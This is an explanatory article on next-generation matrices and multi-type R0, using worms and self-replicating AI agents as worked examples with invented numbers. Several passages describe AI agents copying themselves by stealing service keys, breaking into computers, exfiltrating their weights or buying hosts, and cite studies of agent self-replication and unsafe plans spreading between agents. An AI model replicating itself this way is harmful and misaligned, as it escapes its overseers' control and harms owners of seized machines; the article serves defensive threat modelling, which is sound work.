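# Next-generation matrices and multi-type reproduction numbers for replicators that spread across different kinds of host

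## What a reproduction number counts when hosts differ

The basic reproduction number (R0) is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes while it is infected, in a population where almost no other host carries the infection. Epidemiologists devised it for disease, but it applies to any replicator, meaning anything that makes working copies of itself on new hosts. Examples include a virus, a computer worm, and an AI agent that sets up a running copy of itself on another machine. A host is the unit that can carry one working copy, such as an animal, a machine, or an account with a cloud provider.

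If all hosts are alike, R0 is the product of two quantities. If there are different types of host, such as mosquitoes and people or servers and home computers, a single count of infections is not enough. Epidemiologists then calculate R0 from the whole of a table called a next-generation matrix. For each type of host, the table shows how many hosts of every type, including its own, one infected host infects.

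### One type of host

Suppose that a worm spreads among identical machines. Each infected machine infects 0.15 others per day, and its removal rate, the chance per day that it stops carrying a working copy, is 0.1. The mean infected lifetime is the inverse of the removal rate, ten days here, so

R0 = 0.15 × 10 = 1.5.

van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, splits the daily rate into a transmission constant and the number of susceptible hosts, but the product is the same. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) likewise arrives at the infection rate divided by the removal rate. How removal happens is irrelevant to the count. A machine whose owner wipes it and a machine whose owner throws it away have both stopped infecting others.

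R0 depends on both the replicator and the setting, so the same replicator can have several values. Van den Driessche lists estimates of 14.5 for measles in Ghana in the 1960s and 1.51 for Ebola in Guinea in 2014. The 1918 influenza in Geneva had an R0 of 1.5 in its spring wave and 3.8 in its autumn wave.

The threshold is 1 because at that value each infected host exactly replaces itself. With an R0 of 1.5, a hundred infected machines lead to 150 in the next generation (the machines that the first hundred infect), then 225, then about 338. If the owners clean their machines twice as fast, the mean infected lifetime drops to five days and R0 to 0.75, so the same hundred machines lead to 75, then 56, then 42. Spread is supercritical when the reproduction number is above 1 and subcritical when it is below 1. Subcritical spread dies out, but it can still do harm. At 0.75, the hundred machines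 grow to a total of about 400, including the original hundred, before the last chain ends.

R0 measures spread per generation, not per day. Early on, the number of infected hosts grows roughly as exp[g(R0 − 1)t], where g is the removal rate and t is the time in days. With an R0 of 1.5 and a ten-day lifetime, infections double about every 14 days. With the same R0 and a fifty-day lifetime, they double about every 69 days. Defenders can therefore have much less time to respond to one replicator than to another with the same R0.

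### What the threshold takes for granted

The calculation assumes that infected hosts are still rare, so that nearly every attempt at infection meets a host that does not yet carry a copy. Once a third of the machines in the example are infected or immune, a third of the attempts cause no new infections, and each infected machine infects 1.0 others instead of 1.5. R0 therefore describes the start of an outbreak and is a poor guide to its final size unless one adds a model of how hosts run out.

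Qu and Ashwath (2026) stress in *Structures of the Basic Reproduction Number R0 Across Compartmental Disease Models* that the threshold is strictly local, meaning that it determines only whether a small introduction takes off. In some disease models, including some with an imperfect vaccine, an infection that starts out widespread can persist even when R0 is below 1. Van den Driessche concludes that control may then have to reduce R0 well below 1.

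The same failure could plausibly occur with AI agents, because they can help each other. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. If the agents work independently, a population of any size grows when each agent's expected additions exceed its expected losses, and the ratio of additions to losses is an ordinary one-type reproduction number. If they pool their discoveries, the chance of success rises with the number of agents. In one worked case, a group of 16 agents has a reproduction number of 0.5, gaining half as many members as it loses, but a group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. The figures are illustrative. The assumed rise in success is based on tests of other work, such as mathematics problems and software reproduction, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any present population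 is near its threshold. But the logic is sound, and it means that an R0 below 1, measured on a few agents, does not show that a population of thousands of cooperating agents would shrink.

R0 is an average, so even when it is above 1, a single infected host may be removed before it infects another. Take the worm with an R0 of 1.5 and suppose that both rates stay constant. The next event for an infected machine is removal with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.15) = 0.4, and a new infection with probability 0.6. Let x be the probability that a line starting from one machine eventually dies out. Either the machine is removed first, or it infects another and both lines must die out, so x = 0.4 + 0.6x². The relevant solution is x = 2/3. Two thirds of single introductions therefore die out even though R0 is above 1, so the absence of an outbreak after a few introductions is weak evidence that R0 is below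 1. The chance that ten independent introductions all die out is under 2 per cent.

### Two types of host, and why the plain average fails

Suppose a company has equal numbers of servers and laptops, and a worm spreads among both. The numbers below are invented. Each column describes one infected host over the whole time it is infected, and each row represents a type of host that it infects.

| New infected hosts | From one server | From one laptop |
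|---|---|---|
| Servers | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Laptops | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.6 |

It is tempting to average the totals. Half the hosts are servers and half are laptops, so an infected host picked without regard to type would cause (2.0 + 0.6)/2 = 1.3 new infections, and the worm should spread. It does not. Here is what follows from a hundred infected servers, in expected numbers (hence the fractions):

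| Generation | Servers | Laptops | All infected hosts | Change from the generation before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 20 | 180 | 200 | × 2.00 |
| 2 | 22 | 126 | 148 | × 0.74 |
| 3 | 17 | 102.6 | 119.6 | × 0.81 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 81.9 | 95.6 | × 0.80 |

Infections double in the first generation and then decline, and the factor from one generation to the next settles at 0.8. The middle columns show why. Servers infect more hosts than laptops do, but most of the hosts they infect are laptops. Within a few generations there are six infected laptops to every infected server, and the average is then (2.0 + 6 × 0.6)/7 = 0.8. If the outbreak starts with a hundred laptops instead, the factor is 0.6 in the first generation and then climbs to the same 0.8. The average depends on the mix of infected hosts that the spread produces, which need not match the mix of hosts in the company.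 An analyst who watched only the first generation of the server outbreak would have reported a reproduction number of 2.

R0 therefore depends on which hosts receive the infections as well as on the totals. The totals can stay at 2.0 and 0.6 while R0 changes with the destinations. If new infections always fall half on servers and half on laptops, whichever type causes them, R0 is the plain average, 1.3. If each type infects only its own kind, infection can spread among servers without laptops, and R0 is the larger total, 2.0. If each type infects only the other, two generations multiply infections by 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2, so R0 is the geometric mean, about 1.10 per generation. Qu and Ashwath find all three forms in disease models. A weighted average arises where new infections pass through a common pool and then divide among types in fixed shares. A maximum arises where strains or places do not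 mix, and a geometric mean where infection must alternate between two kinds of host, as malaria does between mosquitoes and people.

However, R0 always lies between the smallest and the largest total. The replicator therefore dies out if every type of host causes fewer than one new infection in total, and it can grow if every type causes more than one. The difficult cases are those where some totals are below 1 and others are above it.

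### The matrix and its dominant eigenvalue

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers with a rule for multiplication. The four entries in the upper two rows of the server and laptop table form a next-generation matrix, usually written K:

K = [0.2 0.1; 1.8 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. To multiply K by a list of infected hosts, one goes along each row. The next generation's servers number 0.2 times the present servers plus 0.1 times the present laptops, and its laptops 1.8 times the servers plus 0.5 times the laptops. Each line of the generations table is the line before it multiplied by K. In general, the entry in row i and column j is the expected number of type-i hosts that one type-j host infects over its infected lifetime, while infected hosts are still rare. Some works swap rows and columns, which leaves R0 unchanged but can badly confuse a reader who compares two of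 them.

Multiplying by K changes the proportions of most mixes of hosts, but a few keep theirs. One server and six laptops, for example, become 0.8 servers and 4.8 laptops, which is still six laptops to each server. Such a mix is called an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks, here 0.8, is its eigenvalue. K has a second eigenvalue, −0.1, which determines how fast any other starting mix approaches the six-to-one mix. Because 0.1 is an eighth of 0.8, the departure from six to one shrinks to roughly an eighth of its relative size with each generation, which is why the table settles so fast.

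R0 is defined as the dominant eigenvalue of K, which is the eigenvalue of largest size and is also called the spectral radius. Van den Driessche credits the method to Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, who proposed it in 1990. With one type of host, K has a single entry and R0 is the product of rate and lifetime. With several types, R0 is the average number of new infections per infected host, taken over the mix of hosts that the spread produces. That mix may not settle. If servers and laptops infect only each other, an outbreak that starts in servers keeps alternating between the two types, and R0 is the growth per generation averaged over the cycle. The threshold is 1 in either case.

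*Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, gives the same reason for using the matrix. When subpopulations differ in susceptibility, following the secondary cases of one infected individual no longer gives the reproduction number, and the modeller has to track infections in each group separately.

### AI agents on four types of host

An AI agent that copies itself is a replicator whose hosts differ considerably. Crawley and Tanaka list several ways agents could multiply. They could steal the keys to a paid model service and run more agents on it, break into other people's computers and install an openly available model, or copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in tests by the security group Palisade Research, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent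 in a year. CleverHans, a research site, charts the spread of a laboratory AI worm by generations of hosts.

The running example has four types of host: cloud accounts, consumer machines, rented GPUs (the processors on which large models run) and nodes of decentralized compute networks, in which many independent owners offer their machines for hire. It makes sense to separate them because they differ in what they can run and how quickly a replicator may be removed. An expert interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that replicating a full language model takes far more resources than copying a small worm. A home computer that could host a worm may therefore be unable to run a large model, while a rented GPU is well suited to one. A cloud provider can suspend an account immediately, whereas the owner of an infected home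 computer may not notice for weeks.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a next-generation matrix for agents that copy themselves among such hosts, though an informal one on a forum would be easy to miss. Crawley and Tanaka present a related one-type model that allows agents to differ but holds the mix of configurations fixed as the population grows. The plain average failed for servers and laptops because the mix changed.

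Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, write down a next-generation matrix for AI agents in which the types are model families. An unsafe plan spreads in the text that one agent passes to another, without creating new copies of the agents. Each entry combines the rate at which an affected agent passes on the plan, the chance that the recipient adopts it, and the time until the first agent recovers or its operators contain it. Wu and colleagues tested something close to the chance of adoption: across four model set-ups, agents that inherited a harmful task in progress carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases. They leave the contact and recovery rates, and therefore the matrix, to future experiments. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses a matrix with invented entries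 for networked and isolated agents to show that an average over a whole fleet hides the feedback between classes.

For the four types of host, then, the numbers have to be invented too:

| Host type | New infections per day, all types | Mean infected lifetime (days) | Total new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Consumer machines | 0.018 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Rented GPUs | 0.16 | 10 | 1.6 |
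| Decentralized nodes | 0.032 | 25 | 0.8 |

An infected cloud account spreads the agent eleven times as fast as an infected consumer machine but lasts a tenth as long, so the two cause almost the same number of infections over their lifetimes. Only infected rented GPUs cause more than one infection each, on average. Whether the agent can spread depends on how often infections of the other three types lead to new infections of rented GPUs, and on how much those three types infect one another.

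## Choosing the host types and what counts as one infected host

The first step in building a next-generation matrix is deciding which hosts to treat as alike. A matrix for n types needs n² entries, so going from four types to eight raises the number of entries from 16 to 64. Using too few types can give the wrong R0, as the plain average did for servers and laptops.

### The state of a host at the moment of infection

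Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, define a type by the "state-at-infection", the state a host is in immediately after it becomes infected. Later stages of the same infection are not separate types. Suppose the worm with an R0 of 1.5 needs two days on average to set itself up on a new machine before it can spread. The machine is infected during those days, and its owner may clean it before set-up ends. With a removal rate of 0.1 per day and set-up ending at a rate of 0.5 per day, the worm survives set-up with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, so R0 falls to 0.83 × 1.5 ≈ 1.25. The set-up stage changes the size of the entry in the next-generation matrix without adding a row or column.

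A host can also change type while infected. In *The Computation of R0 for Discrete-Time Epidemic Models with Dynamic Heterogeneity*, De Jong, Diekmann and Heesterbeek (1994) studied farm animals that move from one stable to another at set intervals. They count every infection an animal causes, in any stable, under the type it had when it caught the virus. Similarly, an infected home computer may become a node in a decentralized compute network when its owner offers it. If infected consumer machines spent 40 of their 50 days as home computers and 10 as network nodes, at the daily rates in the example, each would cause 40 × 0.018 + 10 × 0.032 = 1.04 new infections instead of 0.9, all counted in the consumer-machine column.

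Pellis (2023), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, points out that some types exist before infection, such as a person's age, and others arise with it, such as the strain of a virus. AI agents may need types of the second kind. One home computer might run a small model in full, while an identical one runs a program that depends on a model elsewhere, as a weak device such as a networked television box may depend on a GPU host. If the two computers spread the agent at different rates, they are different types despite their identical hardware.

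### When merging two types is safe

Two kinds of host need separate columns only if their onward spread differs. Home computers may be twice as easy to infect as office computers, but if both cause the same infections afterwards, merging them leaves R0 unchanged. (The easier targets run out first, so the distinction can still affect the final size of an outbreak.)

Merging any set of host types into classes preserves R0 exactly if any two infected hosts from the same class cause the same total number of infections in each class. How those infections are divided among the types in the receiving class does not matter. *Survival Dynamical Systems for the Population-level Analysis of Epidemics* (2019) gives the same condition for linear systems in general, where it is called lumpability, with sources in rows instead of columns. The condition preserves R0 because the class totals in one generation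 then depend only on the class totals in the generation before. The merged matrix gives those totals exactly, and their eventual growth factor is R0.

In the earlier example of the company with servers and laptops, suppose half the laptops are work machines and half are home machines. The table shows two invented cases with the same server column.

| New infected hosts | From one server | Case A: one work laptop | Case A: one home laptop | Case B: one work laptop | Case B: one home laptop |
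|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Work laptops | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Home laptops | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| All laptops | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In case A, every infected laptop causes an average of 0.1 infections in servers and 0.5 in laptops. Merging the two laptop types gives the earlier matrix, [0.2 0.1; 1.8 0.5]. Both this matrix and the full three-type matrix have an R0 of 0.8.

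In case B, the average laptop also infects 0.1 servers and 0.5 laptops, so the merged matrix and its R0 of 0.8 are the same as before. But the true R0 is 1.1. Two infected servers and nine infected home laptops lead to 2.2 servers and 9.9 home laptops in the next generation, which is 10 per cent more of each. The worm can therefore spread, but it appears to die out when the laptop types are merged. Home laptops are half of all laptops but become five sixths of the infected ones. Averaging with weights of five sixths for home laptops and one sixth for the others would give the right R0, but finding those weights requires solving the three-type matrix first.

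Diekmann and colleagues note that types can also merge when every infected host divides its new infections among them in the same proportions, which is why a simple average was correct earlier. If the laptops in case B kept their totals, but every infected host divided its laptop infections equally between work and home machines, R0 really would be 0.8.

Real hosts seldom meet either condition exactly. One can check an approximate merge by building the merged matrix twice, once with the smallest total that any member of a class sends into each class and once with the largest. The true R0 lies between the two results. For case B the limits are 0.2 and about 1.24, so the merge is unsafe. If all the types go into a single class, the limits are the smallest and largest totals (0.8 and 1.6 for the four host types in the example). Bizzotto, Ball and Britton (2026), in *Bounds on R0 and final epidemic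 size*, show that those totals alone cannot give tighter limits.

A merge that preserves R0 can still distort other results. For example, merging cloud accounts with consumer machines would give a poor estimate of daily growth, because their infected lifetimes differ tenfold. Controls can also make a merge invalid. If the owners in case A cleaned only the home laptops twice as fast, each home laptop would cause half as many infections as before, and the two kinds would no longer be interchangeable. Keeping types separate is therefore sensible if defenders can act on one without the other.

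### The four host classes

The four classes differ in how a copy starts running on a host and who can stop it. Terms vary between providers, so the table describes common arrangements.

| Host type | How a copy comes to run there | What ends its stay | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Misuse of an existing account, or a new account that someone pays for | Suspension, recovery by the rightful holder, unpaid bills | The provider or the account holder |
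| Consumer machine | Unwanted software, or software that the owner chose to install | Clean-up, a security update, reinstallation, disposal | The owner, and sometimes a software vendor |
| Rented GPU | A new rental, or misuse of somebody else's | End of the rental, lack of funds, withdrawal of the machine | The provider or the renter |
| Decentralized node | A paid job on a machine that its owner offers for hire | End of the job, lack of funds, the owner going offline | The node's owner or the customer, and the network's operator if it has that power |

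If the different causes of removal act independently and at constant rates, their rates add up. A cloud account in the example lasts five days, so its removal rate is 0.2 per day, which might consist of 0.12 from suspension by the provider, 0.05 from recovery by the holder and 0.03 from unpaid bills. If the provider doubled its rate of suspension, the total would rise to 0.32 per day, the mean lifetime would fall to about 3.1 days, and the expected number of new infections would fall from 1.0 to 0.63. Constant rates fit some causes poorly. For instance, a security update may clean thousands of consumer machines in the same week after months of no effect.

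The merging rule also applies inside each class. A seized account has a rightful holder who may notice and complain, while an account that the agent or an accomplice opened does not. The five-day average could come from seized accounts that last three days and opened accounts that last seven. At 0.20 infections per day, a seized account would cause 0.6 new infections and an opened account 1.4. This difference matters unless new cloud infections always fall on the two kinds in a fixed ratio.

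The classes must not overlap either, or the matrix will count some infections twice. Cloud accounts and GPUs can overlap, for example, because many accounts can rent GPUs. A reasonable convention is to treat a GPU as a separate host only if someone rents it on its own, and otherwise as part of the account that controls it.

### When a group of machines is one host

One cloud account may control many instances, which are virtual machines that its holder can start and stop. If the provider suspends the account, all its instances stop together, so it is natural to count the account as one host and the agent's presence in it as one working copy, however many instances the agent runs. Starting another instance in the same account is then not a new infection, though it may raise the rate at which the account infects others.

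The units have to agree throughout the matrix. The rate of 0.20 new infections per day for a cloud account could come from four instances that each cause 0.05. An analyst who measured one instance but entered its rate as the account's would get 0.25 new infections over five days instead of the correct 1.0.

Epidemiologists have long counted groups in this way. People in a household infect one another easily but soon run out of uninfected relatives, which breaks the assumption that infected hosts are rare. The assumption can still hold for households, because most households have no case at all early in an outbreak. Ball, Pellis and Trapman (2014), in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures II*, review the resulting household reproduction number, which is the mean number of households that one infected household infects. It equals

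μG(1 + μH),

where μG is the mean number of people an infected person infects outside the household and μH is the mean number of further cases inside it after the first. With μG = 0.4 and μH = 2, each infected household infects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 others.

The ordinary R0, which counts people, is about 1.12 in this example if the first case infects both relatives directly. With μG = 0.3, the household number is 0.9 and R0 is about 0.94. Ball and colleagues prove that the two numbers always fall on the same side of 1, with the household number farther away. The choice of unit therefore changes the number but not the conclusion about whether an infection can spread, provided that the analyst models the spread inside groups correctly. Two studies that report 1.2 and 1.12 may describe the same outbreak.

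Groups of different sizes may need different host types, and the way infection reaches groups affects how often each size is infected. Ball and colleagues weight households by size because a randomly chosen person is more likely to live in a large one. Suppose half of all cloud accounts control one machine and half control nine. An agent that reached machines at random would enter a large account nine times out of ten, while one that reached accounts at random would do so half the time.

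The opposite problem arises if a model is too large for one device. Software can divide some models among several networked machines. The cluster is then the host, and it counts as infected only when the whole cluster is working. Counting infected devices instead would greatly overstate the number of working copies. If four consumer machines each have a removal rate of 0.02 per day and the loss of any one stops the model, the cluster's removal rate is 0.08 per day and its mean lifetime is 12.5 days, compared with 50 days for a single machine. Spare machines would lengthen the cluster's lifetime.

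If an existing cluster recruits all four machines for the next one, new clusters form at a rate proportional to the number of existing clusters, and this rate can go into the matrix. If a new cluster forms only when machines controlled by two separate clusters happen to meet, the rate depends on the number of pairs of clusters. Such pairs are negligible while infected hosts are rare, so this route adds nothing to R0, though it could speed up growth later.

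### Copies that someone buys

An agent could also spread by paying for its hosts. These purchases belong in K if their rate is proportional to the number of active copies, because in the method of Diekmann and colleagues each entry comes from a rate per infected host, in a model linearized near zero infections. It makes no difference to the matrix whether a new host was seized or bought, or whether a person or an agent placed the order.

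For example, copies might earn money and spend it on more hosts. If the copy on each infected cloud account earned enough to pay for 0.03 GPU rentals per day, its purchases over five days would add 0.15 to the entry for rented GPUs infected by cloud accounts. This contribution lasts only if the funds per copy do not shrink as the copies multiply. If copies only divide an initial sum among their descendants, each generation has less to spend per copy, so purchases cannot keep pace with the number of copies.

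A fixed shared budget, by contrast, adds new copies at a rate that doesn't depend on how many are already running. Suppose that a sponsor pays for two GPU rentals per day, that each rental lasts ten days, and that each copy causes 0.5 further infections of the same kind by other means. The reproduction number is 0.5, but the population does not die out as long as the sponsor keeps paying. It settles at 40 copies, with two new ones per day from the budget, two from spread, and four removals. If the sponsor stops paying, the population dies out.

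An analyst who mistakenly credited the purchases to the active copies would get a reproduction number that depended on when they measured it. With four copies running, two purchases per day is 0.5 per copy per day, or 5 over ten days, which brings the apparent total to 5.5. With 40 copies running, the same calculation gives 1.0.

Epidemiologists treat infections that arrive from outside a population separately for the same reason. Bizzotto and colleagues give an equation for the final size of an outbreak with separate terms for the reproduction number and a constant external source. With a reproduction number of 0.5 and an external term of 0.1, about 17 per cent of the population eventually becomes infected, even though the infection could not sustain itself. Likewise, if part of a budget is fixed and part grows with the number of copies, only the growing part belongs in K.

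## Building the next-generation matrix and computing R0

Researchers seldom observe the entries of a next-generation matrix directly. A model of spread usually gives the daily rates at which infected hosts infect others, change state, and stop carrying a working copy. A standard procedure converts these rates into infections per lifetime.

Three papers established the next-generation method for computing R0. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, defined R0 as the dominant eigenvalue of the next-generation matrix. Van den Driessche and Watmough (2002), in *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, gave a version that splits a model's equations into two matrices, F and V. A book by Diekmann and Heesterbeek had described a similar split in 2000. The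 matrix produced from F and V often has more rows than the 1990 definition requires, which confused people who tried to reconcile the two. In 2010, Diekmann and colleagues gave a recipe for getting from one to the other.

### From daily rates to a matrix

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every state that an infected host can be in, including states in which it does not yet infect others.
2. Write down how the number of hosts in each state changes per day, and simplify these equations for the case where almost no host is infected.
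3. Put the rates of new infection in a matrix F, and the rates of all other changes, including removal, in a matrix V.
4. Invert V to get the expected number of days that a host spends in each state.
5. Multiply F by the inverse of V to get K, and find its dominant eigenvalue.

Take the worm that needs time to set itself up on a new machine. At any moment, E infected machines are in set-up and I are active. Set-up ends at a rate of 0.5 per day, owners clean machines in either state at a rate of 0.1 per day, and an active machine infects 0.15 others per day if every machine it reaches is uninfected. If s is the uninfected fraction of all machines, then

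change in E per day = 0.15sI − 0.6E

change in I per day = 0.5E − 0.1I.

To linearize these equations at the infection-free state, we set s to 1, its value when no machine is infected. The first term becomes 0.15I, so every term is proportional to E or I. When 2 per cent of machines are infected, the linearized rate is about 2 per cent too high. If a fifth of the machines were immune from the start, s would be 0.8 and the first term would be 0.12I.

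With the states in the order set-up, active, the two matrices are

F = [0 0.15; 0 0] and V = [0.6 0; −0.5 0.1].

As in K, columns are sources and rows are destinations. F has a single non-zero entry because only active machines infect others and every newly infected machine starts in set-up. The diagonal of V holds the total rate of leaving each state. The −0.5 is the flow from set-up to active, which is negative because departures are positive in V and arrivals are negative. As a check, each column of V should add up to the rate at which hosts in that state stop being infected (Brouwer, 2022, *Why the Spectral Radius?*). Both columns here add up to 0.1.

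Software can invert V, but for small models it is as easy to reason out the answer. A newly infected machine spends an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 days in set-up. As before, it becomes active with probability 0.83. It then stays active for ten days on average, so it can expect 8.33 active days. A machine that is already active can expect ten more active days and no time in set-up. Hence

V⁻¹ = [1.67 0; 8.33 10] and FV⁻¹ = [1.25 1.5; 0 0].

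The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1.25 and 0, so R0 is 1.25, which matches the earlier result from direct reasoning. If machines in set-up also infected others, at a tenth of the active rate, the top left entry of F would be 0.015 and R0 would rise by 0.015 × 1.67 = 0.025.

The inverse V⁻¹ appears because the method adds up the time that infected machines spend in each state. If all new infections stopped, V⁻¹ times the starting numbers would give the total expected days that the machines already infected would spend in each state before their owners cleaned them. Multiplying these totals by F gives the expected number of new infections. Brouwer shows that the same relation links each later generation to the one before it, so repeated multiplication by K reproduces the generations of the linearized model exactly.

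Van den Driessche and Watmough list the conditions under which the method works, and two of them matter for AI agents. An uninfected population must stay uninfected, which rules out a sponsor who pays for new copies at a fixed daily rate. Infection must also die out if no new hosts are infected. This condition fails if some hosts keep a working copy forever, because their expected infected lifetime is then infinite and V has no inverse. When the conditions hold, R0 is above 1 exactly when the daily growth rate near the infection-free state is positive.

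### Large, ordinary and small domains

The worm has one host type, but FV⁻¹ has two rows. The second row contains only zeros because no machine is active at the moment of infection. Diekmann and colleagues call FV⁻¹ the next-generation matrix with large domain because it has a row and column for every infected state. The next-generation matrix K covers only the states in which an infection can begin, which are those whose rows in F contain a non-zero entry. Deleting the other rows of FV⁻¹ and the matching columns leaves K, which for the worm is the single number 1.25.

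A dormant state makes the difference clearer. Suppose that 60 per cent of newly infected machines go through the usual set-up, while on the other 40 per cent the worm lies dormant and becomes active at a rate of only 0.1 per day. Owners clean dormant machines at the usual 0.1 per day, so half of them never become active. With the states in the order set-up, dormant, active, the large-domain matrix is

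[0.75 0.45 0.9; 0.5 0.3 0.6; 0 0 0].

For example, a machine in set-up becomes active with probability 5/6 and then infects 1.5 others, of which 60 per cent enter set-up, and 5/6 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Deleting the third row and column gives

K = [0.75 0.45; 0.5 0.3].

K can be reduced further because every infected machine divides its new infections in the same ratio, 60 to 40. We can therefore count newly active machines instead of newly infected ones. Each newly active machine infects 1.5 others, of which a fraction 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 become active, so it leads to 1.05 more active machines. This single number is the next-generation matrix with small domain. In general, the reduction is possible if the determinant of K is zero, as it is here (0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45 × 0.5). The smaller matrix is RV⁻¹C, where F = CR and C has fewer columns than K. Here C is the column (0.6, 0.4, 0) and R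 is the row (0, 0, 0.15).

All three matrices have a dominant eigenvalue of 1.05. The large one is the easiest to program. The small one is often the easiest to solve by hand, but its entries can be hard to interpret. K is usually the best compromise, because each of its entries is a number of new infections caused by one newly infected host. K can also be much smaller than the large-domain matrix. *Reservoir* (2026), a dataset of simulated epidemics, has five infected states for each combination of subpopulation and age group in its default model, but people infected by other people enter only the latent state, so K needs a fifth as many rows.

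Dormancy lowers R0 in the example only because owners clean some machines before the worm becomes active. If they never cleaned dormant machines, the worm would eventually become active on all of them, and the length of dormancy would not affect R0. Longer dormancy would still slow the outbreak's daily growth. Diekmann and colleagues drew this distinction between R0 and growth rate in 1990.

### The matrix for the four host types

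In the running example, the agent can spread from a host as soon as it arrives, and no host changes type. Each type therefore needs only one infected state. V has the removal rates on its diagonal (0.2, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.04 per day) and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has the mean infected lifetimes on its diagonal. The invented matrix F, with the lifetimes added below it, is:

| New infections per day | From one cloud account | From one consumer machine | From one rented GPU | From one decentralized node |
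|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Consumer machines | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| Rented GPUs | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| Decentralized nodes | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Mean infected lifetime (days) | 5 | 50 | 10 | 25 |

Multiplying F by V⁻¹ multiplies each column by the lifetime below it. A rented GPU that infects 0.06 consumer machines per day for ten days infects 0.6 in total. The other entries follow in the same way:

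| New infections per lifetime (K) | From one cloud account | From one consumer machine | From one rented GPU | From one decentralized node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Consumer machines | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rented GPUs | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Decentralized nodes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The totals show only that R0 lies between 0.8 and 1.6. To find it, one can choose any starting mix and multiply by K until the growth factor stops changing. Here is the result for a hundred infected cloud accounts:

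| Generation | Cloud accounts | Consumer machines | Rented GPUs | Decentralized nodes | All infected hosts | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 38 | 38 | 25 | 13 | 114 | 1.140 |
| 3 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 122.6 | 1.075 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 26.7 | 12.9 | 130.8 | 1.067 |
| 5 | 46.3 | 51.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 139.5 | 1.066 |

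For instance, the 38 cloud accounts in generation 2 come from 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 10. By generation 5 the factor has settled at about 1.066, which is R0. The mix of new infections has also settled, at about 33 per cent cloud accounts, 37 per cent consumer machines, 20 per cent rented GPUs and 10 per cent decentralized nodes.

An outbreak that starts with a hundred consumer machines shrinks to 90 in the next generation and then grows to 91 and 96.5, but its growth factor approaches the same 1.066. The growth factor settles quickly because the other three eigenvalues are small, at most about 0.24 in absolute value. Starting the calculation with some hosts of every type is safest. In one of Brouwer's examples, the matrix [0.7 0.4; 0 0.8], R0 is 0.8, but starting with the first type alone would give 0.7 because that type infects only its own kind.

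Only rented GPUs cause more than one new infection each, but that is enough for the agent to spread. Out of every 100 infected hosts in the settled mix, the 33 cloud accounts cause one new infection each. The 37 consumer machines cause about 33 infections in total, and the 10 nodes cause about 8. The 20 rented GPUs cause about 33, a surplus of roughly 12, so the next generation has nearly 107 hosts. That surplus depends on the other types continuing to infect GPUs, but this does not mean that all four types are necessary.

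With an R0 of 1.066, infections grow slowly. The daily growth rate, which is the largest eigenvalue of F − V, is about 0.0033, so infections double roughly every 207 days. A survey of infected hosts on a single day would show a very different mix from the one in the generations table: about 72 per cent consumer machines, 11 per cent decentralized nodes, 9 per cent rented GPUs and 8 per cent cloud accounts. Consumer machines account for little more than a third of new infections, but each one stays infected ten times as long as a cloud account. Weighting the column totals by the survey mix would give about 0.96 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the agent was dying out.

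To add a dormant state to this example, suppose that a copy on a consumer machine starts out dormant and wakes at a rate of 0.08 per day, while the removal rate stays at 0.02. It wakes before being removed with probability 0.8, so the expected active time falls from 50 days to 40. If active machines spread the agent at the same daily rates as before, the consumer-machine column becomes 0.24, 0.40, 0.08 and 0. The large-domain matrix has five rows, one of them all zeros, but K still has four. R0 falls to about 1.006, just above the threshold of 1.

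### Common errors and how to detect them

Swapping the rows and columns of K leaves R0 unchanged, so the error is hard to notice, but it changes nearly everything else. In the example, the totals per source would become 1.3, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so rented GPUs would appear unable to replace themselves. The settled mix would become 25, 20, 37 and 18 per cent. Multiplying in the wrong order, V⁻¹F instead of FV⁻¹, also leaves R0 at 1.066, but it uses the recipient's lifetime instead of the source's. A rented GPU would then appear to infect 3 consumer machines instead of 0.6.

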